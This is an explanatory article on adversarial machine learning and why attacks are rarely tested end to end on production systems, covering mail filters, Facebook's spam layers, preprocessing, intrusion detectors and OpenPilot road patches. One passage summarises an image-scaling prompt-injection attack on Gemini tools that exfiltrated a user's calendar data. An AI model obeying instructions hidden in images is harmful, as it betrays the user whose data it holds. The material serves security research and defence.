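# Why attacks on machine learning are rarely tested on real production systems

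## What a realistic test of an attack has to include

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies attacks on software that learns from data, and defences against them. The field is about twenty years old and became popular after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that minor changes to a picture could make a neural network give a badly wrong answer. Thousands of papers have followed, and most of them attack a single network that the researchers run on their own machines. Companies seldom run a model in isolation, and an attack that defeats the network may not affect the product around it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper from two universities and three companies, surveyed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found that only a fifth experimented on real systems.

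### Models, systems and pipelines

A machine-learning model is the trained component that turns a prepared input into a prediction, such as a score for how likely a message is to be spam. The machine-learning system is the whole product around the model. It includes the code that prepares inputs, hand-written rules, other models, the part that decides how to respond to a score, and sometimes people who review doubtful cases. The system's pipeline is the sequence of stages an input passes through. A production system is one that real users or customers rely on every day.

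A realistic test of a spam filter has to include much that lies outside the model. Suppose a scammer emails an office worker a link to a fake login page, and the office uses Defender for Office 365, a commercial mail filter. Microsoft describes its pipeline in four phases. The first checks the connection and ignores the text. Servers block known bad addresses and domains, and slow down a machine that sends too much too fast. The second phase checks the sender. The filter compares the message with published records of which servers may send mail for a domain. A component that has learned who the worker usually corresponds with also looks for a stranger posing as one of them.

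The filter examines the message's contents only in the third phase. It applies the office's own mail rules, an antivirus engine scans attachments for known malware and identifies their real file types regardless of their names, and machine-learning models check the header, body and links for signs of phishing. If a link looks suspicious, the filter opens it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where software can monitor the page's behavior. The fourth phase begins after delivery. The filter checks the link again when the worker clicks on it, can remove the message from the mailbox if later evidence suggests it is malicious, and accepts reports from users. The exact path depends on how each customer configures the product, and Microsoft warns that the stack will change as the product develops.

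The text classifier that a typical paper would attack is one item in the third phase. A scammer who evades it still has to get past the sandbox and the later recall, and a message from a blocked address never reaches it. Other security products also have layered defences. Apruzzese and colleagues note that in network intrusion detection, traffic that matches a known attack signature is usually handled without machine learning. Facebook's spam defences also have several layers.

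### The vocabulary of attacks

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Apruzzese and colleagues divide it into goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, uses similar categories and adds the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens. The scammer's goal is to steal a password. He may know nothing about the filter, but he can write any text, rent new servers, and perhaps open a mailbox behind the same filter to practise on.

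Papers often describe the attacker's knowledge as either "white-box" (complete) or "black-box" (none). Apruzzese and colleagues found that authors use these terms for quite different amounts of knowledge, and usually only for knowledge of the model. An attacker who knows every parameter of the model but not how the system prepares its inputs has only limited knowledge of the system.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual formal definition, O(x) is the model's output for an input x, and the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that O(x + δ) ≠ O(x), while a person would still take x + δ for the same thing as x. The requirement that the change be small comes from work on images and fits security poorly. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware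 Detection System* that a malicious file with a thousand altered bytes is as useful to an attacker as one with ten, provided it still does its damage.

Evasion means getting a malicious input past a detector. Many papers use the word for any misclassification of an input after training, but Apruzzese and colleagues would reserve it for the attacker's goal, which is more useful here. An attacker can evade a spam filter with an adversarial example, or by sending the message from a hijacked account with a good reputation, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

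An attacker who has a full copy of the model can compute which changes to the input shift the output most. Without a copy, the attacker has two general methods. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a different model, often one trained for the purpose on similar data, and tries them on the target. This works because altered inputs that fool one model often fool others built for the same task. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and uses its answers to adjust them.

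Early query attacks needed the model's confidence scores, which products rarely reveal. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final decision. It starts from a heavily altered input that already gets the wrong answer, then shrinks the alteration step by step while keeping the answer wrong. In principle, this attack can work on products that return only a yes or no, but the attacker still has to be able to send many queries and see each reply.

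### Open, closed and invisible systems

The kind of system determines whether an attacker or researcher can see its replies. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public, as with the driver-assistance program OpenPilot and the language model GPT-2. Users of a closed system can see its inputs and outputs but not its code or components. Google Translate is closed but free to use. The image-recognition service ClarifAI is closed and also restricts use, which services do by charging fees or capping the number of queries.

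The people an invisible system acts on can't see even its output. For example, an office's intrusion detection system may raise an alarm about an employee's computer, an administrator may look at the alarm some time later, and the computer may or may not lose its connection. The employee may not learn whether anything happened, when, or why. How much a person can see depends on their role, and the administrators who control the same system may have its code or may have bought a closed product.

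The office that pays for the spam filter can't see how it works, and the scammer can observe almost nothing about it. If the filter blocks his message in the first phase, he may receive a notice. If it diverts the message later, he hears nothing, just as he would if a worker read the message and ignored it. A query attack therefore gets very little feedback from the filter.

### Fooling the model and beating the system

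End-to-end success means that the attacker gets through every stage of the system and reaches the final goal. Success against the model does not guarantee this and is not always required for it.

The clearest evidence for the first half of that claim comes from attacks on stop signs. Several research groups have designed stickers and patterns that make an object detector miss a stop sign, and they worry that a self-driving car would then drive through. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size signs for five pairings of attack and detector. They filmed the signs at the roadside as a driver in the lane would approach them, from 45 metres away down to 4, and fed the detection rates into a driving simulator. The best attack made its detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, and the average over all five was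 about 45%. They then ran the whole pipeline ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, and the simulated car never crossed the stop line.

The explanation lies in the stages after the detector. A tracker combines detections from successive video frames, so the car can keep hold of a sign that the detector misses in some of them. Distance matters too. One attack cut the detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% at 20 to 25 metres, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign 90.4% of the time, and a car doing 30 miles per hour needs only about 15 metres to brake. The attack did most of its work where the car could afford to miss the sign. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking and tracking, the violation rate rose by around 70%. So the original failures are no proof that the car is safe. They show that their designers had optimised for the wrong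 thing. (The pipeline was itself an assembly of public parts inside a simulator, so none of these figures describes a particular car on the road.)

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that putting even one preprocessing step in front of an image classifier made leading query attacks up to seven times less effective. Preprocessing tends to discard some differences between inputs, so an attack that ignores this wastes queries on changes that never reach the model.

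Attackers can also exploit the same preprocessing. Most image models accept only one fixed size. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that common software frameworks therefore include routines that shrink larger pictures first. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker starts with a harmless picture S and a hidden target T, and looks for a minimal change Δ such that S + Δ still looks like S at full size but turns into T once the system has scaled it down. This is possible because a scaling routine doesn't give every pixel equal weight. The crudest routine, when it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, keeps one pixel in sixteen and discards the rest. An attacker can therefore determine the entire small picture by changing only the pixels that are kept, and a person looking at the large one may notice very little.

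*Decamouflage* (2020) illustrates the attack, which it credits to Xiao and colleagues, with a picture that people see as a sheep but the model receives as a wolf. The model correctly labels the picture it received as "wolf", so the system gives the wrong answer even though the model made no mistake. A robustness test of the model alone would miss this failure.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a write-up by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once a product has scaled them down for its language model. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and Genspark, among others. In the command-line tool, it sent a user's calendar data to an outside address, though only with an add-on whose default settings approved every action without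 asking. The theft also required the model to treat text in the image as a command and the tool to carry it out, so a test that left out the scaling, the model or the tool would have missed it.

A realistic test has to cover the whole system, not just the scaling step. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* attacks the scaling routine and the model together, and finds that most defences built for the scaling routine stop working when the attacker can also exploit the model behind it. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report a similar problem in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, based on full access to deployed Microsoft systems with millions of users. The vulnerabilities they found often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, and testing each model separately would have missed these.

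### What the test needs

A realistic test starts by choosing the target, which is whatever has to fail for the attacker to gain something. For the scammer, that is the entire route from his server to the worker's password. Carlini's talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, which urged the field to attack real systems, used a three-item checklist: new ideas, a real system and a threat model. A realistic test needs both of the last two, because an attack on a real system by somebody with impossible powers is no more realistic than an attack on a toy.

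The input then has to take the same route as an attacker's input. A test message should arrive as mail, from a server, with a header and a sending history. Feeding a prepared list of word counts straight into the classifier skips the first two phases. In Gmail, Nasr and colleagues found that simple rules about file extensions blocked some attachments and sent others to a particular scanner before the model they were studying ran. The real route also includes any mechanism that counts the attacker's mistakes. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system, and they suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspect inputs. A laboratory attack that allows unlimited unnoticed retries leaves out this obstacle.

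The tester also has to be able to see the result. With email this can be simple, because the tester can own both the sending and receiving accounts. But seeing the result doesn't explain it. Apruzzese and colleagues cite Pajola and colleagues, who made Google Translate mistranslate text by altering certain characters. An outsider can't tell whether the model or a preprocessing bug was at fault. At a minimum, the tester should also send an unaltered copy of each malicious input, because an altered message that gets through means little if the original would have got through too.

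Production systems change without notice, so a test result applies only to the version running on the date of the test. This matters most when researchers develop an attack using a public copy of a component and assume that the company runs the same one. Nasr and colleagues checked this assumption by sending sample files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with that of the public copy. They also had the Gmail team's permission in advance and sent malware only to their own accounts. Permission protects both the researchers and the other people who depend on the system during the test.

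These requirements conflict. The closer a target is to what a company really runs, the less an outsider can usually see of it, and the less say she has over its version or the terms of access. A researcher has four options, each with a different drawback. She can build a replica of the company's pipeline and test it freely, but companies rarely publish their designs, so she can't know how close the replica is. She can look for an open deployed system, one that real users run in the same form that she can inspect, but few companies release what they run. She can probe a closed system from outside, but with few queries, answers that explain little, and possibly no right to test it. Or she can work with the owner, who can remove most of these obstacles, but she has to find somebody at the company who will talk to her and has a reason to agree.

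## Rebuilding a production pipeline in the laboratory

A researcher who builds a replica can attack it as often as she likes, inspect every stage, and break it without harming anybody's mail. But she has to decide what to include, and many researchers include very little. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed 88 papers and found that a fifth reproduced a pipeline by building only its model. Their account of Facebook's spam defences, written with a Facebook employee, shows how much that can leave out.

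### Facebook's four layers

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link to his site. Papers on evading spam detectors mostly assume that he faces one classifier, which examines the content, blocks or allows it, and lets him see the decision. At Facebook, the content classifier is the last of four layers, and the spammer has to get through all of them.

The automation layer tries to detect when a program is acting in place of a person. It covers both reading and posting, whether or not the visitor has logged in. It would stop a query attack that makes thousands of attempts in a short time, however good the attack's adversarial examples were.

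The access layer checks whether the poster got permission to post by legitimate means. Posting requires an account, and most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts, though attackers also use fake advertiser accounts and stolen access tokens (digital keys that let a program act for a user).

The activity layer analyses behaviour. Spammers can't reach their goal by acting like ordinary users, so they differ in whom they contact, what mix of actions they take, and how fast they act.

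Only the application layer examines the post for nudity, hate speech, gun sales and other forbidden content. This layer contains the deep-learning models that papers usually attack. If the earlier layers work, most of the violations that reach it are small in scale and come from real users. So a researcher who copies only the nudity detector is reproducing the component that professional spammers are least likely to reach.

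Copying all four layers separately wouldn't be enough either, because the output of one layer can change how another behaves. If the fake-account detector finds an account suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block, the activity layer may give that account a lower rate limit. The system then treats the same picture more strictly because of the account that posted it. Each layer can also mix several kinds of model with hand-written rules. After a detection, a separate response layer chooses whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs), or wait and see, and it may respond differently to two identical posts.

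A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him. It might have been the picture, the account, or how fast he posted, so he has to try changing all of them. A laboratory attacker who sees the classifier's decision after every small change avoids a large part of this problem.

This description contains no thresholds, rules or pass rates. Another researcher could use it to copy the system's layout but would have to make up most of the details of each component. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this. They think an outsider who doesn't know the internal architecture could hardly build a system that works the same way, and they suggest that companies publish more outlines like this so that experiments at least start from a realistic layout.

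### Input handling

A researcher can often find out which formats and sizes a product accepts, but usually has to guess whether the system then crops or compresses a picture, how it shrinks it, and in what order these steps happen. There are good measurements of how much a wrong guess about this stage affects the results.

Sitawarin and colleagues put ordinary preprocessing steps in front of ResNet-18, a widely used public image classifier, and ran four query attacks. They scored each attack by the average distance between the original picture and the altered one, with a smaller distance meaning a better attack. Their main finding, that preprocessing made attacks up to seven times less effective, therefore refers to the size of the alteration and not to how many attacks succeeded.

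With no preprocessing, the best attack needed an average distance of 3.6. When the system first shrank pictures from 1,024 pixels a side to 224 by keeping one pixel from each block, an attack that ignored the shrinking needed 16.5. When the system shrank them by blending neighbouring pixels, such an attack needed 25.5, a sevenfold increase over no preprocessing. The ratio of 16.5 to 3.6 is about 4.6, the same as the ratio of 1,024 to 224, as one would expect if the attack spread its changes evenly over the whole picture while only one pixel in 21 reached the model. Once Sitawarin and colleagues adapted the attack to the shrinking step, the distance fell to 3.7 when the system kept one pixel per block and 6.0 when it blended pixels. Cropping raised the distance only from 3.6 to 4.2.

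Running the attack for longer didn't close the gap. In a test with another of the four attacks, improvement levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the version that ignored preprocessing remained less effective.

If researchers wrongly guess that the product has no preprocessing and leave it out of the replica, a simple attack looks stronger than it would be against the product. If they include the right preprocessing but test only attacks that ignore it, the product looks safer than it is, because a real attacker might work out what the preprocessing does.

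Sitawarin and colleagues showed that this can take few queries. Their method first uses about 40 queries to find two pictures that get different labels even though they differ by the smallest possible step in a single pixel. The pair is so close to the model's decision boundary that almost any disturbance is likely to change at least one of the labels. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and alters both pictures in a way that this step would erase. If the guess is right, neither label changes; otherwise, one probably will, and the attacker tries another guess. On models that anyone can query through the hosting site Hugging Face, the method needed about 49 queries on average to identify a common resizing step, and 632 when the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels.

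The method works only if the system returns a label for every picture and the attacker's list of guesses includes the true preprocessing step. The spammer on Facebook would not get those labels. Several preprocessing steps in a row are also harder to undo. When the system resized, cropped and then compressed each picture, knowing the full sequence cut the distance for one attack from 283 to 154, but without preprocessing the distance was only 19.

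Input handling also includes checks that reject invalid inputs, such as a recording played to a voice-command system in place of a live speaker. Evtimov and colleagues found that these checks were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected in the Microsoft systems they examined. An outsider would struggle to copy the checks because there is less public data to train them on. At the time, the benchmark data set for detecting fake recordings held 18,000 utterances, while one for transcribing speech held more than 65,000. A replica built from public data may therefore have a decent speech model but a poor copy of the check.

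### Features and training data

Features are the quantities that a system computes from a raw input and passes to the model. For a picture they are mostly the pixels, so an outsider can guess them. The features used in network intrusion detection are much harder to guess. They might include the length of the longest packet in a connection, the number of packets, or the average gap between packets, and outsiders can't see which ones a product uses.

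Researchers usually take the features from a popular public data set and assume that the product uses similar ones. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in their review of attacks on intrusion detectors, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, that this isn't guaranteed. They have proposed a defence that selects features an attacker can't easily change. For example, an attacker can make his packets longer by padding them, but he can't choose how many bytes the target sends back. If the replica relies on packet length and the product relies on the size of the replies, padding will fool the replica but not the product. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude that an attack fails when it would work on the product.

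Many experiments skip the raw input and change the feature values directly, which can produce traffic that no network could carry. In a real connection, an attacker can't make the total duration longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions, but an experimenter can enter that combination as feature values. Even when the values are consistent, an attacker has to turn them back into packets that the receiving computer accepts and that still do their damage. elShehaby and Matrawy note that existing attacks seldom come with a thorough check that the packets still do their damage.

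Training data is usually out of reach too. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data. Researchers can collect similar public examples, but they have to guess the mix, labels and age of the company's data.

Researchers who rebuild a pipeline in the laboratory may be tempted to give the attacker more than he would really have. elShehaby and Matrawy criticise a botnet attack by Debicha and colleagues for this. (A botnet is a group of hijacked computers under one person's control.) The attacker realistically prepares his traffic on a substitute model and never queries the target, but the experiment also assumes that he has half of the target's training data. He would be unlikely to collect that much labelled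 traffic by listening in from a few infected machines. Two models trained on overlapping data are likely to make similar mistakes, so this kind of replica makes transfer attacks look more effective than they would be in practice.

### Models, thresholds and rules

A company may say publicly what kind of model it uses, but outsiders have more difficulty finding out how many models it uses and what each one does. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages) that contained several image classifiers. One identified logos, another compared the page's appearance with that of known sites, and another looked for password forms. A researcher who builds only the logo classifier can count a blurred logo as a success, even though the real system might still have recognised the form.

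The threshold is the score at which a system acts. Outsiders can see at most the action and have to guess the score. Suppose an altered page lowers the model's phishing score from 0.95 to 0.45. The attack succeeds if the threshold is 0.5 but fails if it is 0.4, even though the model and the page are the same. The commercial detector automatically blocked or allowed most pages and sent uncertain ones to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. A replica with a single threshold has no uncertain category, so it would record an evasion where the company would have sent the page to an analyst.

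Hand-written rules are even less visible, since an outsider can discover a rule only by happening to trigger it. Evtimov and colleagues could read the code that combined the models' outputs, and they describe how one flaw they found there can spread. Models often act on the outputs of other models, so if the first fails to stop an invalid input, the next has to process an input it wasn't designed for. If an attacker prepared the input, this can compromise the whole system. Even a merely strange input makes the later models and code behave unpredictably, which reveals information about the system that helps the attacker with the next attempt.

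This complicates the usual lesson that real systems are harder to attack than isolated models. A researcher could copy every model perfectly and still miss these flaws, because she would have written the connecting code herself, and her replica would then be safer than the product. Evtimov and colleagues don't give failure rates, so we can't tell from their findings how often this happens elsewhere. But they do show that leaving out stages doesn't always make attacks look easier than they are.

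### Rate limits, responses and delays

A researcher can discover some rate limits by reading the documentation or running into them, but limits that depend on how suspicious an account looks, as Facebook's may, are harder to discover. A replica without rate limits will allow attacks that nobody could finish against the real product.

In a public contest in 2021, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors, with no limit on submissions. Apruzzese and colleagues report that four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries would have ruled out only the approach that used 9,982. But the query count is a poor guide to effort. The two specialists who used 320 queries made their last submission on day 42, while the person who used 608 had finished by day 12.

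The response to a detection matters because attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt. If the attacker loses an account with each failure, a method that needs 300 attempts also needs a supply of accounts. A replica that returns "blocked" and waits for the next input lets the attacker keep trying without that penalty. Evtimov and colleagues also noticed that when physical objects designed to fool a model were shown on video, the prediction came close to the attacker's goal in some frames and moved far away in others. They suggest that a system could treat this flickering as a sign of an attack. A replica that scores each frame by itself would miss it.

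Delays are also difficult to copy. To learn whether the commercial detector had caught his page, a phisher would have had to subscribe to the security company's product, visit the page through it, and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. The researcher may know there is a delay but not how long it is or what affects it. If her replica returns results immediately, an attack that would take weeks can appear to take an afternoon.

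Some papers on intrusion detection assume that the attacker has broken in far enough to read the administrators' alarms. elShehaby and Matrawy reasonably ask why an attacker with that much control would calculate gradients when he could use trial and error. He might instead try to infer the detector's behaviour from indirect signs, such as response times or dropped packets, but these also vary with the load on the network and the hardware.

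### Retraining

Companies retrain their models because spam, malware and ordinary traffic change. Outsiders seldom know how often a company retrains or on what data, and the simplest replica is never retrained.

elShehaby and Matrawy tested what difference this makes. They built three versions of an intrusion detector from public traffic recorded in 2018, two of them neural networks and the third a support vector machine, a simpler kind of model that here separated harmless from malicious traffic with a flat boundary. The attacker knew everything about each model on a given day and could change its feature values directly. The researchers then retrained each model once a day on a random sample of all the traffic up to that point, with no adversarial examples in it.

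The accuracy of the support vector machine fell from 0.998 to 0.150 when the attacker's knowledge was current, but returned to 0.998 when that knowledge was one day old. The neural networks recovered less completely. Under one of the stronger attacks, one network's accuracy fell from 0.997 to 0.584 when the attacker's knowledge was current, but was 0.930 when the knowledge was one day old and 0.971 when it was two days old. Old knowledge probably weakens these attacks because they push an input just across the nearest boundary between "malicious" and "harmless", and retraining moves the boundary.

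A frozen replica therefore probably exaggerates the success of attacks that depend on exact knowledge of the model. The size of the effect is much less certain. The experiment covered three days and used a detector the researchers had built themselves. They also altered the harmless traffic as well as the malicious traffic, which no attacker would do, so the accuracy figures aren't evasion rates. An attacker who pads packets at random uses no knowledge of the model, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to make little difference to such an attack. They also cite work by Angioni and colleagues in which an update made a model vulnerable to inputs it had previously resisted.

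A replica that retrained every night would also have made the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined look safer than they were, because those systems were updated slowly. The surrounding code often relied on a model's outputs following a particular pattern, so engineers couldn't simply swap in a new version. Where a system worked with stored outputs, they had to keep the old model running beside the new one until the new one had produced enough data. Known weaknesses in the models therefore often lasted a long time.

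### The access that papers assume

All this guessing would matter less if outsiders could usually check a replica against the original. The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives some idea of how often they can. Its 271 participants answered between April and July 2023, and each described the access that outsiders had to one AI project. For 32.8% of the projects, outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs, but had no access to the training data or the model. For 25.1% they had no access to anything. Another 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the result, which leaves an attacker with only transfer attacks or blind guesses. (A quarter of the participants left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered.)

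An attacker with full knowledge needs access to both the model and its inputs, and only 4.1% of participants reported that combination. The figure rises to 34.6% for attackers who don't need access to the model. Attacks that rely on queries are therefore much closer to practice than attacks that rely on a complete copy of the model, although they still don't fit most systems in the sample.

The number of queries is another obstacle. Grosse and colleagues compared the participants' answers with earlier surveys of evasion attacks made without access to the model, and of model stealing, in which someone uses a system's outputs to train a copy of its model. A researcher might also use model stealing to build a replica.

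| Queries | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many | Participants allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Most of the evasion papers described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but hardly any participants reported a limit in that range. Companies tended to allow either almost no queries or an unlimited number. An attack that needs a few hundred queries would be possible against at most about 29% of the systems. More than half of those had no limit, and their owners could easily add one.

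Papers on poisoning, in which the attacker plants bad examples in the training data, make similarly generous assumptions. Grosse and colleagues took 16 of these papers from an earlier survey, and in 13 of them the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the data. Fewer than 11% of the participants drew that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might plant bad examples.

About half of the participants behind these percentages had models in production, and only 13.7% of their companies worked in cybersecurity, so the sample can't show how accessible spam filters or malware detectors are. Three quarters of the companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe. The answers also cover only the access practitioners knew about, and an attacker may find other ways in. Still, the mismatch in the number of queries is so large that a different sample probably wouldn't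 remove it.

### Why pass rates don't simply multiply

Suppose the researcher has built her replica anyway, and wants to turn what she knows about each stage into an estimate for the whole pipeline. If an input has to pass every stage in turn, the probability of end-to-end success is

P(success) = P(passes stage 1) × P(passes stage 2, given that it passed stage 1) × P(passes stage 3, given that it passed stages 1 and 2) × …

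Here is an invented example. A scammer sends 1,000 phishing emails to an office. The sender checks let 800 through, a rate of 0.8. The text model lets through 720 of those, a rate of 0.9. The sandbox that opens suspicious links stops half of the 720, which leaves 360, and the filter later removes half of those from the mailboxes before anyone opens them. The scammer ends up with 180 emails in front of readers:

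0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18

A paper about the text model would report a success rate of 90%, while the scammer gets 18%.

Now suppose she knows every rate except the sandbox's. The other three multiply to 0.36, so end-to-end success is 0.36 times the unknown rate. That gives 3.6% if the sandbox lets through one email in ten and 32.4% if it lets through nine in ten. By comparison, improving the attack on the text model until it never fails would raise the original 18% only to 20%. If the sandbox and the later removal could each have any rate between 0.1 and 0.9, end-to-end success could be anywhere from 0.7% to 58%, and the careful measurement of the text model would add almost nothing to the estimate.

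Testing each stage separately and multiplying the pass rates can fill such gaps only if an email's chance of passing one stage does not depend on whether it passed the previous one. Suppose that when she tests each stage alone on the 720 emails that reach the sandbox, half pass the sandbox and half escape later removal. Multiplication gives an end-to-end success rate of 18%, but the actual rate depends on which emails each stage catches. If both stages catch links to newly registered websites, they stop the same 360 emails, the other 360 get through, and the rate is 36%. If the sandbox catches the new websites and the later check catches the old ones, nothing gets through.

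Real stages are often connected in such ways. At Facebook, a suspicious score in one layer can make the next one stricter, so the second layer's pass rate depends on how the input got through the first. Attackers also adapt. The joint attack in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* got past most defences that protected only the scaling routine. The vulnerabilities that Evtimov and colleagues found in the combining code don't belong to any single stage, so testing each stage separately would not have produced a rate for them.

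Repeated attempts raise the same difficulty, because their outcomes may not be independent. A scammer who sent five emails to the same worker would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through if each had an independent 18% chance, but the filter may block his server after the second, or all five may fail for the same reason. To get the right rates, the researcher has to send one set of inputs through the stages in order, with the history that a real attacker would have built up, and count how many remain after each stage. She can do this with a replica, but the counts will depend on any guesses she made about how the stages work.

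## Finding an open system that is really in use

A researcher who could download a company's code wouldn't have to guess its thresholds and rules. Few companies allow that, but some products that people use every day have public code. An open system is a far better target if it is already in use. The driver-assistance program OpenPilot steers cars, while the language model GPT-2 has to be built into a product before it does anything for users.

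### Four degrees of openness

A developer who releases open weights publishes a model's trained parameters, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Anyone can then run the model and attack it with full knowledge of its parameters. But a company that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions, filters and connections to other software, and a researcher who downloads the weights gets none of these.

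An open component is a part that a company publishes and also runs inside a closed product, as Google does with Magika, the file-type detector in Gmail. Researchers can inspect that part but have to guess what the rest of the product does.

An open product is a complete program, including the code that prepares the model's input and acts on its output. A researcher can run the whole pipeline on her own machine, but this doesn't tell her whether anyone else runs it, or whether they changed it first.

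A researcher can download the same software that real users run only when an open product is deployed unchanged. Even then, the users' settings and hardware may differ from hers.

Researchers can easily overstate how open a test was. They can truthfully say that millions of people use a model even if they tested none of the products through which people use it.

### How many open products there are

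Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Product Beyond the Model*, searched for open products on GitHub, the most popular site for public code. They wanted finished software for end users that contained at least one machine-learning model, and they left out tools for programmers. In an ordinary search for "machine learning", only one of the first 500 results was a product. Most machine-learning projects on the site are things like code libraries, research experiments and demonstrations.

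They therefore narrowed the field in steps, beginning with 430,902 reasonably popular and recently updated projects. Removing those that described themselves as tutorials, demos and the like left 300,508. A search of the code for signs of a user interface left 26,386, and a search for signs of machine learning left 11,257. They couldn't automate the last step, so they inspected about 4,000 projects by hand, starting with those that showed the most signs of machine learning. They ended up with 262 products.

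The true number is higher, since about 7,000 candidates were not inspected. The search also covered only phone apps and four programming languages, so it would have missed desktop and server products written mainly in C or C++, which include much driving and mail-filtering software. But other methods found no new products. Earlier collections of machine-learning projects contained four products, all of which the search had already found. Nahar and colleagues also asked practitioners on several sites, including a Slack channel with 32,000 members, and received two suggestions, neither of which met their definition.

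Few of the 262 seem useful for studying attacks. Nahar and colleagues examined 30 of them in detail, half chosen for popularity or size and half at random. The 30 include Text Fairy, which reads text from photographs and has more than 10 million downloads, and Seek, which identifies plants and animals. None is a spam filter, a malware detector or a driving system. In 13 of the 30, the model is an optional extra, such as the facial-expression detector in the video-conferencing program Jitsi Meet, and an attacker would probably gain little by fooling it.

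These products also lack most of the stages that make company pipelines hard to attack. In 23 of the 30, the program displays the model's prediction and leaves the decision to the user, and 21 don't process the prediction any further. An attack that fools the model therefore usually fools the product too, which isn't true of a system like Facebook's. Two exceptions are Seek, which refers uncertain cases to a second model online, and the subtitle editor Subtitle Edit, which checks the text its models produce before displaying it.

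### Driver assistance

OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system developed by Comma.ai, has both a real pipeline and users whom an attack could hurt. It keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one in front, and drivers install it by mounting Comma.ai's camera device in their own cars. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, chose it partly because it was then the only open lane-centring system in production, and it already supported over 80 car models. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, reported more than 300 supported models, over 10,000 users and more than 100 million miles driven.

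Sato and colleagues designed a patch that looks like a dirty road repair and makes the model detect a lane that bends to one side. Because the system limits how fast the steering can change, one misread camera image moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour. The patch therefore has to mislead the model in image after image, and the camera's view in each one depends on where earlier errors have steered the car. To account for this, Sato and colleagues simulated the car's movement while optimising the patch's pattern.

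An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the least conspicuous patches succeeded 97.5% of the time, after 0.9 seconds on average. A simpler attack optimised the patch for a single image, without simulating how the car would move. With a patch 12 metres long, it never succeeded, while the full method succeeded 66% of the time. This is a good reason to test the steering along with the model.

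Even so, nobody drove a car over a printed patch. Sato and colleagues tested the steps separately:

- They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera device. The software decided to steer 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed the patch to cause.
- In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time.
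- On a dead-end road, they fed the errors straight into the software of a real Toyota Camry. It hit cardboard boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

These steps don't quite add up to a test of the whole attack. The miniature patch represented one 12 metres long, a length at which a third of the attacks on recorded drives failed. The simulated crashes used a patch 70 metres long, and the errors in the Camry came from the simulator. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they did no end-to-end test on the road, citing safety and a lack of access to private test tracks.

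OpenPilot is also only part of the car. The Camry's emergency braking came from Toyota, and it never activated in the ten collisions. Chen and colleagues studied these surrounding protections in a simulator, to which they had to add emergency braking, a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, and a copy of the firmware check that blocks extreme commands on OpenPilot's real hardware. They tested three arrangements for the braking because cars differ. Some switch emergency braking off while driver assistance is running, some base it on the camera predictions that the attack has corrupted, and some give it a separate sensor. Chen and colleagues concluded that a separate sensor was critical. Drivers of different cars with the same release of OpenPilot can therefore have quite different protection against the same patch.

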